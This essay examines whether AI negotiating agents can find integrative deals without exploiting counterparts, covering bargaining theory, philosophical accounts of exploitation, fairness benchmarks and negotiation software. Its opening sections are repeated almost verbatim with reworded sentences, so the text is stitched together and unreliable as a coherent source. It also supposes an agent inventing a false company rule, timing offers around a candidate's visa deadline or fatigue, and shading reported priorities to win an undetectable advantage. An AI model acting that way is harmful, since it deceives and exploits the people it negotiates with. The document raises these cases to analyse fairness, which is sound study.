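# Can AI negotiating agents find integrative deals without exploiting the people they face?

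## What is an integrative deal, and when does a good bargain become exploitation?

In a negotiation, the parties look for an agreement that each prefers to walking away. They often care about the same issues to different degrees. A firm selling machinery may care most about early payment, while the buyer cares most about a long warranty. If the buyer pays early and the seller extends the warranty, both can do better than if they met halfway on each issue. Negotiation researchers call this an integrative deal, which is an agreement that uses differences in priorities, beliefs or circumstances to give both sides more.

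AI systems can now do this bargaining on someone's behalf. Such a system is called an agent, and the person or organisation it represents is its principal. The counterpart is the party on the other side, whether a person, another agent, or the person behind that agent. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *PieArena* that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students on cases from a negotiation course. An agent that understands both sides well enough to find a good trade can usually also estimate how little the counterpart would accept, and loyalty to its principal gives it a reason to push the deal down to that level.

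### A job offer with two issues

Suppose an employer and a job candidate still have to agree on salary, within a band both accept, and on flexibility, meaning how far the candidate may choose where and when to work. Any split is possible on either issue. The candidate puts 70 points on full flexibility and 30 on the top of the pay band. The employer puts 70 points on paying the bottom of the band and 30 on full control of the working week. Each side values a deal at the sum of its points, from 0 to 100.

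The candidate also has another offer worth 40 points, and the employer has another applicant worth 40. These are their walk-away values, what each gets if there is no deal. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the usual term for the alternative itself, BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The bargaining range is the set of deals that give both sides at least their walk-away values, and the surplus is whatever a deal yields beyond those values.

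| Outcome | Candidate | Employer | Joint value | Surplus (candidate / employer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 / 0 |
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 / 10 |
| Candidate takes all the flexibility, employer all the salary | 70 | 70 | 140 | 30 / 30 |
| Employer takes all the salary and 40% of the flexibility | 42 | 82 | 124 | 2 / 42 |

The even split wastes 40 points of joint value, the sum of what the two sides get. If the employer gives up its half of the flexibility, it loses 15 points and the candidate gains 35. If the candidate gives up their half of the salary in return, they lose 15 points and the employer gains 35. Each side ends up 20 points better off than under the even split. This exchange of concessions across issues is called logrolling.

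The 70/70 trade lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In this example the frontier is two straight lines. It starts at 0/100, where the employer has everything. Each tenth of the flexibility that the employer then gives up adds 7 points to the candidate's score and takes 3 from the employer's, until they reach 70/70. After that the employer has only salary left to give, and each tenth of it adds 3 points to the candidate's score and takes 7 from the employer's.

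The 42/82 deal is on the frontier too, so it's efficient in the economist's sense, and its joint value is 24 points higher than that of the even split. Yet the candidate would have been 8 points better off with the even split. The most any employer could get from a candidate with a walk-away value of 40 is just under 83 points, so an employer with 82 has taken nearly all it could. Anyone who graded a negotiating agent only on joint value or efficiency would rate this deal above the even split.

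### Creating value and claiming it

Creating value means raising the joint value of a deal, while claiming value means taking a larger share of it. Compared with the even split, the 42/82 deal creates 24 points, and the employer claims all of them plus 8 that the candidate would have had under the even split. Zhu and colleagues score their agents on creating and claiming separately, recording the size of the "total pie" beyond the walk-away values and each side's share.

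The idea that conflict can end in something better than compromise is about a century old. In *Constructive Conflict*, the management thinker Mary Parker Follett (1925) listed domination, compromise and integration as the main ways of dealing with a conflict. In her example of integration, another reader in a small room in the Harvard Library wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door, which gave the other reader more air and kept Follett out of the north wind, so neither gave up anything they wanted. Logrolling falls short of this because the candidate in the 70/70 deal gives up the higher salary. Follett's first rule for reaching integration was to put one's cards on the table, which is risky when the other side may exploit what one reveals.

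The modern terms come from Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's 1965 study of bargaining between unions and employers. As Walsh explains in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, one side's gain in distributive bargaining is necessarily the other's loss, while in integrative bargaining the parties reframe or enlarge the issue so that both can come out ahead. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015) argue in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* that Walton and McKersie meant a spectrum, and that almost no real negotiation sits wholly at one end. They object to later readers who treated the distinction as a choice between a crude method and a noble one. In the job offer, for example, an employer that keeps a tenth of the flexibility gains 3 points while the candidate loses 7, so the same demand claims value for the employer and shrinks the total.

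Fisher and Ury's popular advice on integrative bargaining is to look at interests instead of stated positions, invent options that help both sides, and settle what remains by objective criteria. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, the philosopher David Luban (1985) objects that a party can sometimes enlarge the total only by accepting less for itself. In his example, one strategy gives A 2 and B minus 2, while another gives each of them 1. The cooperative advice favours the second strategy, but it's hard to see why A would follow it without some concern for B. The employer with 82 points is in A's position. Moving to 70/70 would gain the candidate 28 points, but the employer would lose 12. The candidate has already conceded the whole salary issue and has nothing left to offer in return, so an agent that considers only its principal's score will stay at 82.

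Objective criteria don't clearly fix this proposed answer, because each side will prefer the criteria that suit it. Luban cites experiments by the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa in which parties consistently overrated their own case, even when told to be impartial.

### Mutually advantageous exploitation

In moral philosophy, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. This is easy to recognize when the victim ends up poorer, as in a swindle. The case of the candidate with 42 points is harder to judge, because the candidate agreed to the deal and is 2 points better off than with no deal at all.

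The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer centered his book *Exploitation* (1996) on deals of this sort, which he called mutually advantageous exploitation. In his standard case, described in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, a hardware shop owner raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard. A buyer who values the shovel at more than $30 that morning gains by paying, so if the owner exploits the buyer, it can only be by charging too much.

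Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, argued that an exploiter in such a case doesn't gain at the other party's expense, and that the exploited party "can himself have no grievance". Wertheimer replied that Feinberg was comparing the sale only with no sale. A sale at $15 was also possible, and compared with that the buyer has lost something. Within the bargaining range, a better price for one party is a worse price for the other. The same holds for the candidate, who could have had 40, 42 or 70, and for whom 42 is a gain over 40 but a loss compared with 70.

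I find nothing to object to in that reply as far as it goes, but it relies on a fair price already being known.

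## What is an integrative deal, and when does a good bargain become exploitation?

A negotiation is a search for an agreement that every party prefers to walking away. The parties often care about the same issues to different degrees. A firm selling machinery may care most about early payment, while the buyer cares most about a long warranty. Both can then do better than meeting halfway on every issue, because each can concede on what matters less to it and hold firm on what matters more. Negotiation researchers call an agreement integrative when it uses differences in priorities, beliefs or circumstances to make both sides better off.

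AI systems can now do this bargaining. A system that negotiates on someone's behalf is an agent, and the person or organisation it represents is its principal. The counterpart is the party on the other side, whether a person, another agent, or the person behind that agent. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students on cases from a negotiation course. An agent that understands both sides well enough to find a good trade can usually also estimate the least the counterpart would accept, and loyalty to its principal gives it a reason to push for that minimum.

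### A job offer with two issues

Suppose an employer and a job candidate still have to settle salary, within a range both accept, and flexibility, meaning how far the candidate may choose where and when to work. They can compromise at any point on either issue. The candidate gives 70 points to full flexibility and 30 to the highest salary. The employer gives 70 points to the lowest salary and 30 to full control of the working week. Each side adds up its points, so a deal can be worth anything from 0 to 100 to either of them.

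The candidate also has another offer worth 40 points, and the employer has another applicant worth 40. These are their walk-away values, what each gets if there is no deal. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury called the alternative itself a BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The bargaining range is the set of deals that give both sides at least their walk-away values, and the surplus is whatever a deal yields beyond those values.

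| Outcome | Candidate | Employer | Joint value | Surplus (candidate / employer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 / 0 |
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 / 10 |
| Candidate takes all the flexibility, employer all the salary | 70 | 70 | 140 | 30 / 30 |
| Employer takes all the salary and 40% of the flexibility | 42 | 82 | 124 | 2 / 42 |

The even split wastes 40 points of joint value (the sum of what the two sides get), though it looks reasonable. If the employer gives the candidate its half of the flexibility, the employer loses 15 points and the candidate gains 35. If the candidate then gives the employer their half of the salary, the candidate loses 15 and the employer gains 35. Each side ends up 20 points better off than under the even split. This exchange of concessions across issues is called logrolling.

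The 70/70 trade lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that nobody can change to help one side without hurting the other. In this example the frontier is two straight lines. At one end the employer has everything (0/100). Each tenth of the flexibility the candidate gets adds 7 points to the candidate's score and takes 3 from the employer's, until they reach 70/70. After that only salary is left to hand over, and each tenth adds 3 points to the candidate's score and takes 7 from the employer's.

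The 42/82 deal is also on the frontier, so it is efficient in the economist's sense, and its joint value is 24 points higher than the even split's. But the candidate gets 8 points less than in the even split. The most the employer could get from a candidate with a walk-away value of 40 is just under 83 points, so its 82 is close to the maximum. Anyone who graded a negotiating agent on joint value or efficiency alone would score this deal above the even split.

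### Creating value and claiming it

Creating value means raising the joint value of a deal, and claiming value means taking a larger share of it. Compared with the even split, the 42/82 deal creates 24 points, and the employer claims all of them plus 8 that the candidate would have had. Zhu and colleagues score agents on the two separately, recording the size of the "total pie" beyond the walk-away values and each side's share.

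The idea that a conflict can end in something better than compromise is about a century old. In *Constructive Conflict*, the management thinker Mary Parker Follett (1925) listed domination, compromise and integration as the main ways of dealing with conflict. In her example of integration, another reader in a small room in the Harvard Library wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door, which gave the other reader more air and kept Follett out of the north wind, so neither gave up anything they wanted. Logrolling does require concessions, and the candidate in the 70/70 deal gives up the higher salary. Follett's first rule for reaching integration was to be open about what you want, which is risky when the other side may use that information against you.

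The modern vocabulary comes from Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's 1965 study of bargaining between unions and employers. As Walsh explains in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, one side's gain in distributive bargaining is necessarily the other's loss, while in integrative bargaining the parties reframe or enlarge the issue so that both can gain. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015) argue in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* that Walton and McKersie meant a spectrum, and that hardly any real negotiation sits wholly at one end. Later readers had turned it into a choice between a crude method and a noble one. The job offer combines distributive and integrative bargaining. Between 42/82 and 70/70 on the frontier, an employer that keeps a tenth of the flexibility gains 3 points and the candidate loses 7, so the same demand claims value and shrinks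 the total.

Fisher and Ury popularized integrative bargaining by advising negotiators to look at interests instead of stated positions, invent options that help both sides, and settle what remains by objective criteria. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, the philosopher David Luban (1985) objected that a party can sometimes enlarge the total only by accepting less for itself. In his example, one strategy gives A 2 and B −2, while another gives each of them 1. The cooperative advice is to take 1 each, but A seems to have no reason to follow it unless A cares about B. The employer with 82 points is in A's position. Moving to 70/70 would gain the candidate 28 points and lose the employer 12. The candidate has already conceded the whole salary issue and has nothing left to offer in return, so an agent that maximizes only its principal's score will stay at 82.

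Objective criteria don't obviously fix the proposed answer, because each side will prefer the criteria that suit it. Luban cites experiments by the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa in which parties consistently overrated their own case, even when told to be impartial.

### Mutually advantageous exploitation

In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. Exploitation is easier to identify when the victim ends up poorer, as in a swindle. The candidate with 42 points is a harder case, because they agreed to the deal and it left them 2 points better off than no deal.

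The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer built the book *Exploitation* (1996) around deals of this sort. Wertheimer's standard case, in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, is a hardware shop owner who raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard. A buyer who values the shovel at more than $30 that morning gains by paying. If the owner exploits the buyer, it can only be by charging too much for something worth buying. Wertheimer calls this mutually advantageous exploitation, in which both parties gain but the division of the gains is unfair to one of them.

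Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, had argued that an exploiter in such a case doesn't gain at the other party's expense, and that the exploited party "can himself have no grievance". Wertheimer replied that Feinberg was comparing the sale only with no sale. A sale at $15 was also possible, and the buyer is worse off than he would have been at that price. Within the bargaining range, a better price for one party is a worse price for the other. The candidate could have had 40, 42 or 70, so 42 is a gain compared with 40 but a loss compared with 70.

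The reply works when everyone already knows a fair price, such as what a shovel sold for the day before the storm. A bundle of pay and working hours usually has no such price.

### Consent, weakness and outcome

Three different complaints could lie behind the charge that the employer exploited the candidate at 42/82, and they need different evidence.

One concerns consent. Suppose the employer's agent falsely told the candidate that company rules cap home working at three days a week, and the candidate took 42 believing nothing better was on offer. This is misrepresentation, which means giving the counterpart a false picture of one's facts, priorities or alternatives through a false statement or a misleading silence. In Wertheimer's example, a car seller winds the odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000. The buyer agrees to the sale, but the consent isn't valid because the buyer was misinformed.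 Coercion also invalidates consent, and Wertheimer defines it narrowly, as a threat to make someone worse off than some baseline if they refuse. On this account, threatening to ring the candidate's current boss would be coercion, but threatening to hire the other applicant is not, since the candidate has no claim to the job.

A second complaint is that an agent can take advantage of a candidate's weakness without lying. Suppose the candidate's visa runs out on Friday, and the agent, having worked this out, delays its final offer until Thursday night. Or suppose the candidate is tired and losing track of what each package is worth, and the agent keeps rearranging the packages. *Exploitation* (Wood, 1995) defines exploiting a person as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and doesn't treat that as wrong by definition. This is sensible, because chess players exploit each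 other's weaknesses without doing anything wrong. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation doesn't exploit the patient at all, even though the patient can hardly refuse.

Only some ways of taking advantage of a person's weakness, then, count as exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) describes one useful distinction, which John Locke drew in 1661. Locke thought a merchant may sell corn at the going rate in a town near famine, even if that rate is high. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, because that price comes from one buyer's particular need. An agent that tailors its offers to what it has inferred about a single counterpart is closer to the anchor seller than to the corn merchant.

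The remaining complaint is about the outcome alone. Suppose a well-informed candidate under no special pressure bargains badly and ends up with 42. That is 2 points above no deal, 8 below the even split and 28 below the full trade, so whether it is too little depends on which of these one compares it with. Exploitation also can't depend on the outcome alone. Hospital volunteers get nothing for their work, and Wertheimer thought it would be odd to say that the hospital exploits them.

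Benjamin Ferguson has proposed adding a condition about the exploiter's state of mind, so that A exploits B if A gains unfairly and believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs B. The words "ought to" matter a lot when an agent does the negotiating, because a principal who sees only a signed contract worth 82 points may believe nothing about how the candidate fared.

### Two benchmarks, and why neither is neutral

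The outcome complaint needs a number. Economists have two obvious ones to offer.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. In the job offer, the full trade scores 30 × 30 = 900, the even split 10 × 10 = 100, and the 42/82 deal 2 × 42 = 84. Nash derived the rule from four conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If the situation is symmetrical, the gains should be equal. Ruling out deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the solution. And the solution shouldn't depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. The job offer is symmetrical, so the first two conditions are enough to single out 70/70.

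The other benchmark is equal division of the surplus, the deal on the frontier where both sides gain the same number of points. Here that is also 70/70, with each side gaining 30. The two benchmarks match only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Suppose the candidate's other offer falls through, lowering their walk-away value to 10, and the employer finds a better second applicant, worth 60.

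| Walk-away values (candidate / employer) | Nash solution | Equal surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 / 40 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 70 |
| 10 / 40 | 70 / 70 | 49 / 79 |
| 10 / 60 | about 52 / 78 | 35 / 85 |

The job and the priorities are the same in every row, and only the alternatives change. In the last row, the 42/82 deal gives the candidate *more* than an equal share of the surplus, so an employer's agent could truthfully call it generous.

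Both benchmarks take the walk-away values as given, wherever they came from. In an example from the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a traveller must sell her phone at once because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With time she might get $1,000 for it, but the only buyer at hand can get it for far less, and the Nash solution falls along with her lowest acceptable price. John Rawls objected more generally that "to persons according to their threat advantage" is not a basis for justice (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). But Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a whole society, and it doesn't follow that the parties to one contract must cancel out every inequality they bring to it.

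The equal-surplus benchmark assumes that a point for the candidate is worth as much as a point for the employer. It gives badly wrong results when one side has much more at stake. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker dying of thirst pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by this benchmark the hiker exploits the seller.

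Nash's rule avoids comparing points across people, but it can give the needier person a smaller share. Luban describes two people, Rich and Poor, who may share $1,000 if they agree on a division. Rich offers $100 and threatens to leave, and Poor accepts. Suppose Rich's satisfaction rises in proportion to the money, while Poor's rises with its square root because the first dollars matter most to Poor. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, then gives Poor about $333. That is more than Rich offered, but Poor's greater need keeps the share well below half.

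Nash also assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. A person and a capable AI agent are unlikely to be equally skilled, and bargainers rarely know each other's preferences fully. Other sets of conditions for the solution are also defensible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's conditions with a different set of four, which leads to a different unique solution.

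Wertheimer preferred a market test, which compares the deal with what each side would have got in a competitive market where everyone was reasonably well informed. For the candidate, that means the terms similar people get from similar employers when both sides have other options. This is probably the most practical of the three tests for ordinary jobs and the least useful for an unusual package. Critics object that gathering information takes effort, so a party who has done the research may deserve to profit from it, and that someone who forgot their lunch can't complain about paying for a sandwich.

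A deal can be fair or efficient without being both. The even split divides its surplus equally but wastes 40 points. The encyclopedia entry argues that such a deal can still be fair, because fairness doesn't require getting the most out of a bargain, though rationality may.

### The case that hard bargaining wrongs nobody

Many people would defend the employer at 42/82. It had no duty to hire this candidate, and nobody would have complained if it had hired the other applicant and left this candidate with 40. On this view, offering the candidate 42 can't be worse.

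According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them if one has the right not to deal, both sides gain and consent, and no third party suffers. In *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, Richard contrasts this with what he calls the reasonable view, that an employment relationship can be exploitative even when the employer owes the worker nothing beforehand. Most writers on exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. One can also accept it and conclude that perhaps walking past someone in need is worse than we usually think, and offering them bad terms is no better.

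For negotiating agents, the provisos matter most. The claim defends an employer whose counterpart understood the situation accurately and consented. It does not excuse the invented company rule, and it is weak where an agent has worn down a tired person's judgement. If the consent was sound and the agent used no special weakness, the case against 42/82 depends entirely on a benchmark, and people can reasonably disagree about the benchmark.

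Forbidding bad deals can also leave the weaker party with no deal. Wertheimer answered that a party with a lot to gain will often accept fairer terms if harsher ones are forbidden. In the job offer example, suppose a rule requires that any deal give the candidate at least 60 points. The employer could still make about 74, far above its walk-away value of 40, so it would sign. But if the employer's other applicant were worth 80, it would hire that applicant instead, and the candidate would end up with 40 points rather than 42.

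## Why do people miss joint gains, and did earlier negotiation software help?

In the job offer, the 70/70 trade is easy to find because both sides' points are visible. Real negotiators know only their own priorities and have to guess the other side's. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people guess by giving pairs of volunteers private score sheets that allow a good trade and watching whether they find it.

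### How people find trades, and how they miss them

Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis ran an early experiment of this kind, published as *Development of Integrative Solutions in Bilateral Negotiation* (1975). Students played the buyer and the seller of three appliances. Each had a private list showing their profit on each appliance at each of nine prices. The buyer gained from low prices and the seller from high ones, but the appliance that mattered most to the buyer mattered least to the seller. A pair that logrolled, with each player conceding on the appliance that mattered least to them, therefore earned more than a pair that met in the middle on all three. Pairs earned the most jointly when they treated the task as a shared problem and each player also had a high profit target to defend.

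The simplest way to find the trade is for each side to say what matters most to it. A bargainer can also find it without disclosing anything, by proposing several packages worth the same to them and seeing which one the other side prefers. The candidate in the job offer could propose full flexibility at the lowest salary, or the highest salary with four-sevenths of the flexibility. Both are worth 70 points to the candidate, but the employer would get 70 points from the low-salary package and about 13 from the high-salary one, so its preference would show that it cares far more about pay.

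Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that frequent offers covering several issues at once went with higher joint gains, even after they controlled for how much information the pairs shared. In a separate study of senior managers, negotiators with little trust in the other side made such offers more often than trusting ones did. The offers worked best for managers who thought about the package as a whole instead of issue by issue. Part of the link may run the other way, since pairs that already understand each other's priorities will put more issues into one offer. Still, these offers seem to give people who don't trust each other a way to find trades.

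Many people never look for a trade because they assume there isn't one. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) distinguished two versions of this assumption. In the fixed-sum error, negotiators think the other side's priorities mirror their own, so any gain for one must be an equal loss for the other. A candidate making this error would assume that the employer also cares most about flexibility. In the incompatibility error, negotiators think they disagree on an issue when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the job offer also includes a start date, and both sides would like 1 September. If the employer assumes the candidate wants a long break first, and the candidate assumes the employer wants someone in August, they may agree on a date that suits neither.

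Thompson and Hastie found that many negotiators failed to notice interests that were completely compatible and settled for worse deals. This error appeared to be unrelated to missing trades across issues, so a negotiator who has learned to look for such trades may still bargain over a start date when both sides want the same one.

Researchers call a deal a lose-lose agreement when both sides would have preferred another available deal. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. Compatible issues, on which both sides want the same outcome, make an unusually clean test. Neither side has to concede anything, so failure on them is hard to blame on tough bargaining. The review shows that people often overlook shared interests, but it can't show how often real contracts contain them,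 because the experimenters built the compatible issues into the tasks.

Talking more doesn't always help. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, O'Connor (1997) compared cooperative pairs with self-interested ones. The cooperative pairs reached settlements by exchanging information, and those who exchanged more understood each other better. The self-interested pairs shared little, and sharing more was not linked to better understanding. On compatible issues, the outcome depended largely on the first offers. This makes sense if people pad their opening demands. An employer that asks for an August start only to have something to concede later hides that it would be happy with September.

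De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon pooled 28 studies in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000) to test whether caring about the other side helps negotiators find joint gains. They compared "prosocial" negotiators, who wanted both sides to do well, with "egoistic" ones, who cared only about their own result. The prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown, but not when it was low.

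The result fits Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual concern theory, in which people solve problems together when they care about the other side's outcome and also insist on their own. Two agreeable people with weak demands can stop at a 50/50 split because neither is unhappy enough to keep looking. If the candidate and the employer each insist on 65 points, that split isn't enough, and only a trade can satisfy both. But the effects varied with how the experiments treated pairs who reached no agreement. Firm negotiators presumably risk more deadlocks, so an analysis that leaves deadlocks out will overstate how well they do.

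### Letting a formula divide the issues

If people miss joint gains because they misjudge each other's priorities, they could give those priorities to a neutral procedure that finds the trade for them. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised the best-known procedure of this kind, Adjusted Winner, in the 1990s. Each party divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it wants to win each one.

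Suppose two business partners, A and B, are splitting up and must divide the client list, the workshop and the machines.

| | Clients | Workshop | Machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's points | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B's points | 30 | 25 | 45 |

The procedure starts by giving each item to whoever put more points on it. A gets the clients and the workshop, worth 80 points to A, and B gets the machines, worth 45 points to B.

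A is now ahead and must hand something over until the scores are equal. The procedure divides A's points by B's points for each item A holds and starts with the item that has the lowest ratio. The ratio is 30/25, or 1.2, for the workshop and 50/30, or about 1.67, for the clients. A loses 1.2 points for every point B gains from the workshop, so handing it over closes the gap with a smaller loss to A.

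If A hands over a fraction *x* of the workshop, A's score falls to 80 − 30*x* and B's rises to 45 + 25*x*. The scores are equal when *x* = 35/55, or 7/11. A then keeps the clients and 4/11 of the workshop, B gets the machines and 7/11 of the workshop, and each has about 60.9 points. If A had handed over part of the client list instead, each would have ended up with only about 58.1.

If both partners assign their points honestly, the result is on the Pareto frontier and their scores are equal. Neither would want to swap shares, since each holds more than half of the total value by their own valuation. At most one item needs to be divided, which is practical for a workshop and some machines but harder if that item can't be split, such as a pet.

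Adjusted Winner produces the 70/70 trade in the job offer. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame proved in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* that both sides benefit as their priorities diverge. If the candidate had put 90 points on flexibility and the employer 90 on salary, each would have scored 90. With identical priorities, each would have scored 50. But the procedure ignores walk-away values, so an employer with another applicant worth 75 would refuse the 70/70 deal.

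The procedure also relies on the parties to report their points truthfully. Suppose A knows B's points exactly and reports 36 for the clients, 26 for the workshop and 38 for the machines. A still outbids B on the clients and the workshop, but appears to value them much less than A really does. The procedure first gives A 62 reported points and B 45, so A has to hand over only a third of the workshop to equalize the scores. Each partner then has 53.3 reported points, but A's share is worth 70 points by A's real priorities.

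| | A's real score | B's real score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both report honestly | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| A shades the report, knowing B's points | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| A makes the same report, but B's points are really 38/25/37 | 43.1 | 50.8 |

The shaded deal is still on the Pareto frontier, and its joint value is slightly higher than that of the honest deal. Neither an efficiency test nor a comparison of the reported scores, which are equal, would detect the lie.

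The last row shows why lying is risky. If B actually put 38 points on the clients, A loses the item A wants most by reporting 36, and ends up with 43.1. An honest report would have given A about 56.5 against the same partner. Pacuit and colleagues conclude that honesty is the only safe policy in Adjusted Winner, though not always the best one. Scheller (2017) proved that with two items, the potential loss from manipulating is always larger than the potential gain. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides manipulate to the same degree and get exactly what honesty would have given them.

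These results are reassuring when two people know equally little about each other's preferences. Misreporting is risky for A because A does not know B's points, so the risk shrinks as A's estimate of them improves. A party with a very good model of the other side could misreport its own points fairly safely, while a party without one could not safely do the same.

### Improving a deal after it is done

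People may be reluctant to reveal their priorities while everything is still at stake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, suggested waiting until they have a deal. After the parties reach an agreement as usual, a neutral party learns in confidence what each side cares about and proposes a different agreement that both would like better. If either side refuses, the original deal stands. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a version without the neutral party, in which the parties pause before carrying out the agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it.

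If the candidate and the employer had settled on the even split, a neutral could propose 70/70, and neither would risk anything by considering it. But the neutral would still have to choose which deal to propose, because every frontier deal from 50/79 to 79/50 leaves neither side worse off than the even split, and those deals divide the extra value very differently. A shrewd bargainer might also fight harder in the first round because the first deal sets the floor for the second.

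Raiffa's post-settlement bargaining recovers gains that both sides missed, but it can't correct an unfair division such as the 42/82 deal once the candidate has signed it. That deal is on the frontier, so the candidate can gain points only if the employer loses some, and the employer can veto any such change.

Inspire tested the idea on a large scale. *Negotiation and the Web* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998) describes it as the first negotiation support system on the World Wide Web. Its users played the buyer and the seller of bicycle parts and negotiated over price, delivery, payment and returns. Each issue had a few options, which made 180 possible packages. Before bargaining, users rated the issues and options, and the software turned their ratings into a private score for every package. They then exchanged offers and messages anonymously for up to several weeks, saw how each offer scored,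 and could follow the history on a graph. In its first year Inspire had 596 users from more than 30 countries, and 217 of their negotiations produced usable data.

When a pair agreed, Inspire checked whether any other package would suit both better. If so, it showed them up to five efficient packages, none worse for either side than the deal they had. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) examined 528 cases in which a user had reached agreement. In 318 (60.2%), the deal was inefficient. Only 66 of those 318 users tried to improve it, and 26 of the 66 (39.4%) still didn't choose an efficient package. By these figures, the extra step raised the share of users with efficient deals from about 40% to about 47%.

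Distrust of the scores does not seem to explain why some users turned down joint gains. Of those with inefficient deals, 63.8% rated the scores as very or extremely useful. Belief in the scores did not distinguish users who continued negotiating from those who stopped, and neither did the friendliness of the other side, the number of messages or the time left before the deadline. Users who had sent more offers, and more offers with messages attached, were more likely to continue. Cray and Kersten thought that exchanging offers may build momentum. They also allowed that a hard negotiation may leave people less satisfied with their deal and more willing to reopen it.

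Tiredness may also make people miss joint gains. The negotiation scholar G. Richard Shell found in his own research that after a hard-fought, complex deal most negotiators "were tired and wanted to stop". An agent doesn't get tired, so this obstacle, at least, may be a human one. It is hard to tell from Inspire's figures how much the software itself helped, because Cray and Kersten had no comparison group bargaining over the same case without it. Kersten and Noronha explain that people used Inspire mainly for research, teaching and training, so the stakes were mostly educational.

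### From One Accord to Smartsettle

The engineer Ernest Thiessen wanted software of this kind to settle real disputes. *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (Thiessen and McMahon, 2000) describes One Accord, the system he built before Smartsettle. A human facilitator first helps the parties write a draft agreement with a blank for every unresolved issue. Each party then privately enters into the software how much it cares about each issue. The parties exchange proposals until they reach a tentative deal. The software, which alone has access to both sets of preferences, then looks for a package that improves on that deal for everyone.

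Their worked example is an invented dispute between a state environmental agency and a paper mill that pollutes a river. The parties have seven issues to settle, including the type of scrubber, a subsidy and a temporary closure of the plant. They get stuck on whether the agency will guarantee the scrubber, a yes-or-no question on which they can't split the difference. The software breaks the deadlock by proposing a different package that is worth as much to each side as its own last proposal. Both accept, and the software then finds an improvement worth nearly $90,000 to each of them.

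In the story, the agency wants the mill to close while it installs the scrubber. The mill complains about a two-month closure, though its managers have privately concluded that they could make good use of the downtime. The two sides' interests are compatible here, but the mill is hiding this to win concessions elsewhere. One Accord can use this shared interest only if the mill tells the software something different from what it has been telling the agency.

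*Computer-Assisted Negotiations of Water-Resources Conflicts* (Thiessen et al., 1998) presents ICANS, an earlier negotiation program. Thiessen and McMahon report that it produced average gains of 16% for each party in a Cornell University study, where participants worked on a case of similar complexity. The gain is respectable, but the system's developer reported it, and it comes from an exercise.

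Smartsettle, the successor, comes in two forms. Smartsettle Infinity handles many issues and several parties, so it can look for trades. Smartsettle ONE handles a single sum of money between two parties. With nothing to trade against the money, it can't create value by logrolling, although a quick settlement saves legal costs.

Thiessen and Holt (2017) explain the single-issue version with a disability claim in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*. Both sides make visible bids as usual, and each also makes a bid that the software shows to nobody. In the first hidden bids, the claimant would accept $55,000 and the insurer would pay $40,000, so there is no deal. In the next session, the claimant comes down to $48,000 and the insurer goes up to $54,000. The bids now overlap, and the software must pick a figure between them.

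Many blind-bidding systems would choose the midpoint, $51,000. Smartsettle ONE favours the side that made the smaller last move, on the theory that it was being reasonable earlier. It weights each final bid by the size of the move that led to it:

(7,000 × 48,000 + 14,000 × 54,000) / 21,000 = 52,000

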